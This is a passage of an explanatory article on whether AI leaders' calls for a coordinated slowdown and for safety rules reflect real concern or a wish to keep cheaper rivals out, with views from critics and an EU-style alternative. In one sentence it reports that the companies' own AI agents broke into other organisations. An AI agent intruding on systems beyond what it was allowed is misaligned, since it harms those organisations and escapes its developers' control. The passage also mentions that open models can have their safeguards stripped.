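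Monitoring AI developers also takes less labor than it used to. Paul Bouchaud, the only researcher on the AI Forensics study of Grok, used Google's Gemini to estimate the age and sex of people in thousands of images. Ten years ago, that would have required many assistants. Gemini will have misjudged some ages, but a small group can now check many developers at once, so scrutiny of each company needn't fall as the number of developers grows, even if the number of people monitoring them stays the same. Like other outside tests, though, this method only works on what a company's products do in public.

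The leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, when the market was more crowded than ever. Amodei and Altman mostly wanted companies to slow down together, which is what a company afraid to slow down alone would ask for. Their calls therefore don't necessarily contradict the claim that rivals make companies careless.

### Do warnings keep rivals out?

Critics also see a commercial motive for those calls. Max von Thun, who directs the Open Markets Institute's European branch, told Tom's Hardware that many AI companies were sincere about safety but had little to protect them from cheaper competitors. He warned against letting them form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who researches Chinese AI governance at King's College London, thought the leaders had real safety concerns but called the timing "very suspicious", because they were asking for a slower pace just as Chinese open models undercut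 their companies' prices.

The charge is stronger for some proposals than for others. OpenAI reportedly supports tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips. Those limits would hurt its Chinese rivals and do OpenAI almost no harm, so its support is weak evidence of how worried it is. Expensive testing rules could also favour large companies. A $10 million safety test would be 0.02% of annual revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 2% for one that earns $500 million.

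A slowdown at the frontier is a poor way to keep rivals out because it slows the leaders first. If American companies stopped for six months and Chinese developers kept going, an average lead of four months could disappear. The leaders would gain only if the slowdown bound everyone, which may be one reason they want an international agreement. They also paused some of their own training in 2026 and lost time to their rivals.

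The warning that open models can be stripped of their safeguards is true, even when it is self-interested. But OpenAI and Anthropic are poor judges of whether a rival's open model is more dangerous than their own closed ones, especially after their own agents broke into other organisations. The argument that a few developers are easier to watch than many has the same problem, because it strongly favours those few.

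Von Thun would rather have public authorities set the rules, as the European Union does when it requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them and report serious incidents. One way to tell protective rules from self-serving ones is to ask whether they would burden the company proposing them. A law requiring every frontier developer to let outside evaluators publish their findings, including those about models used only inside the company, would constrain OpenAI at least as much as any newcomer.
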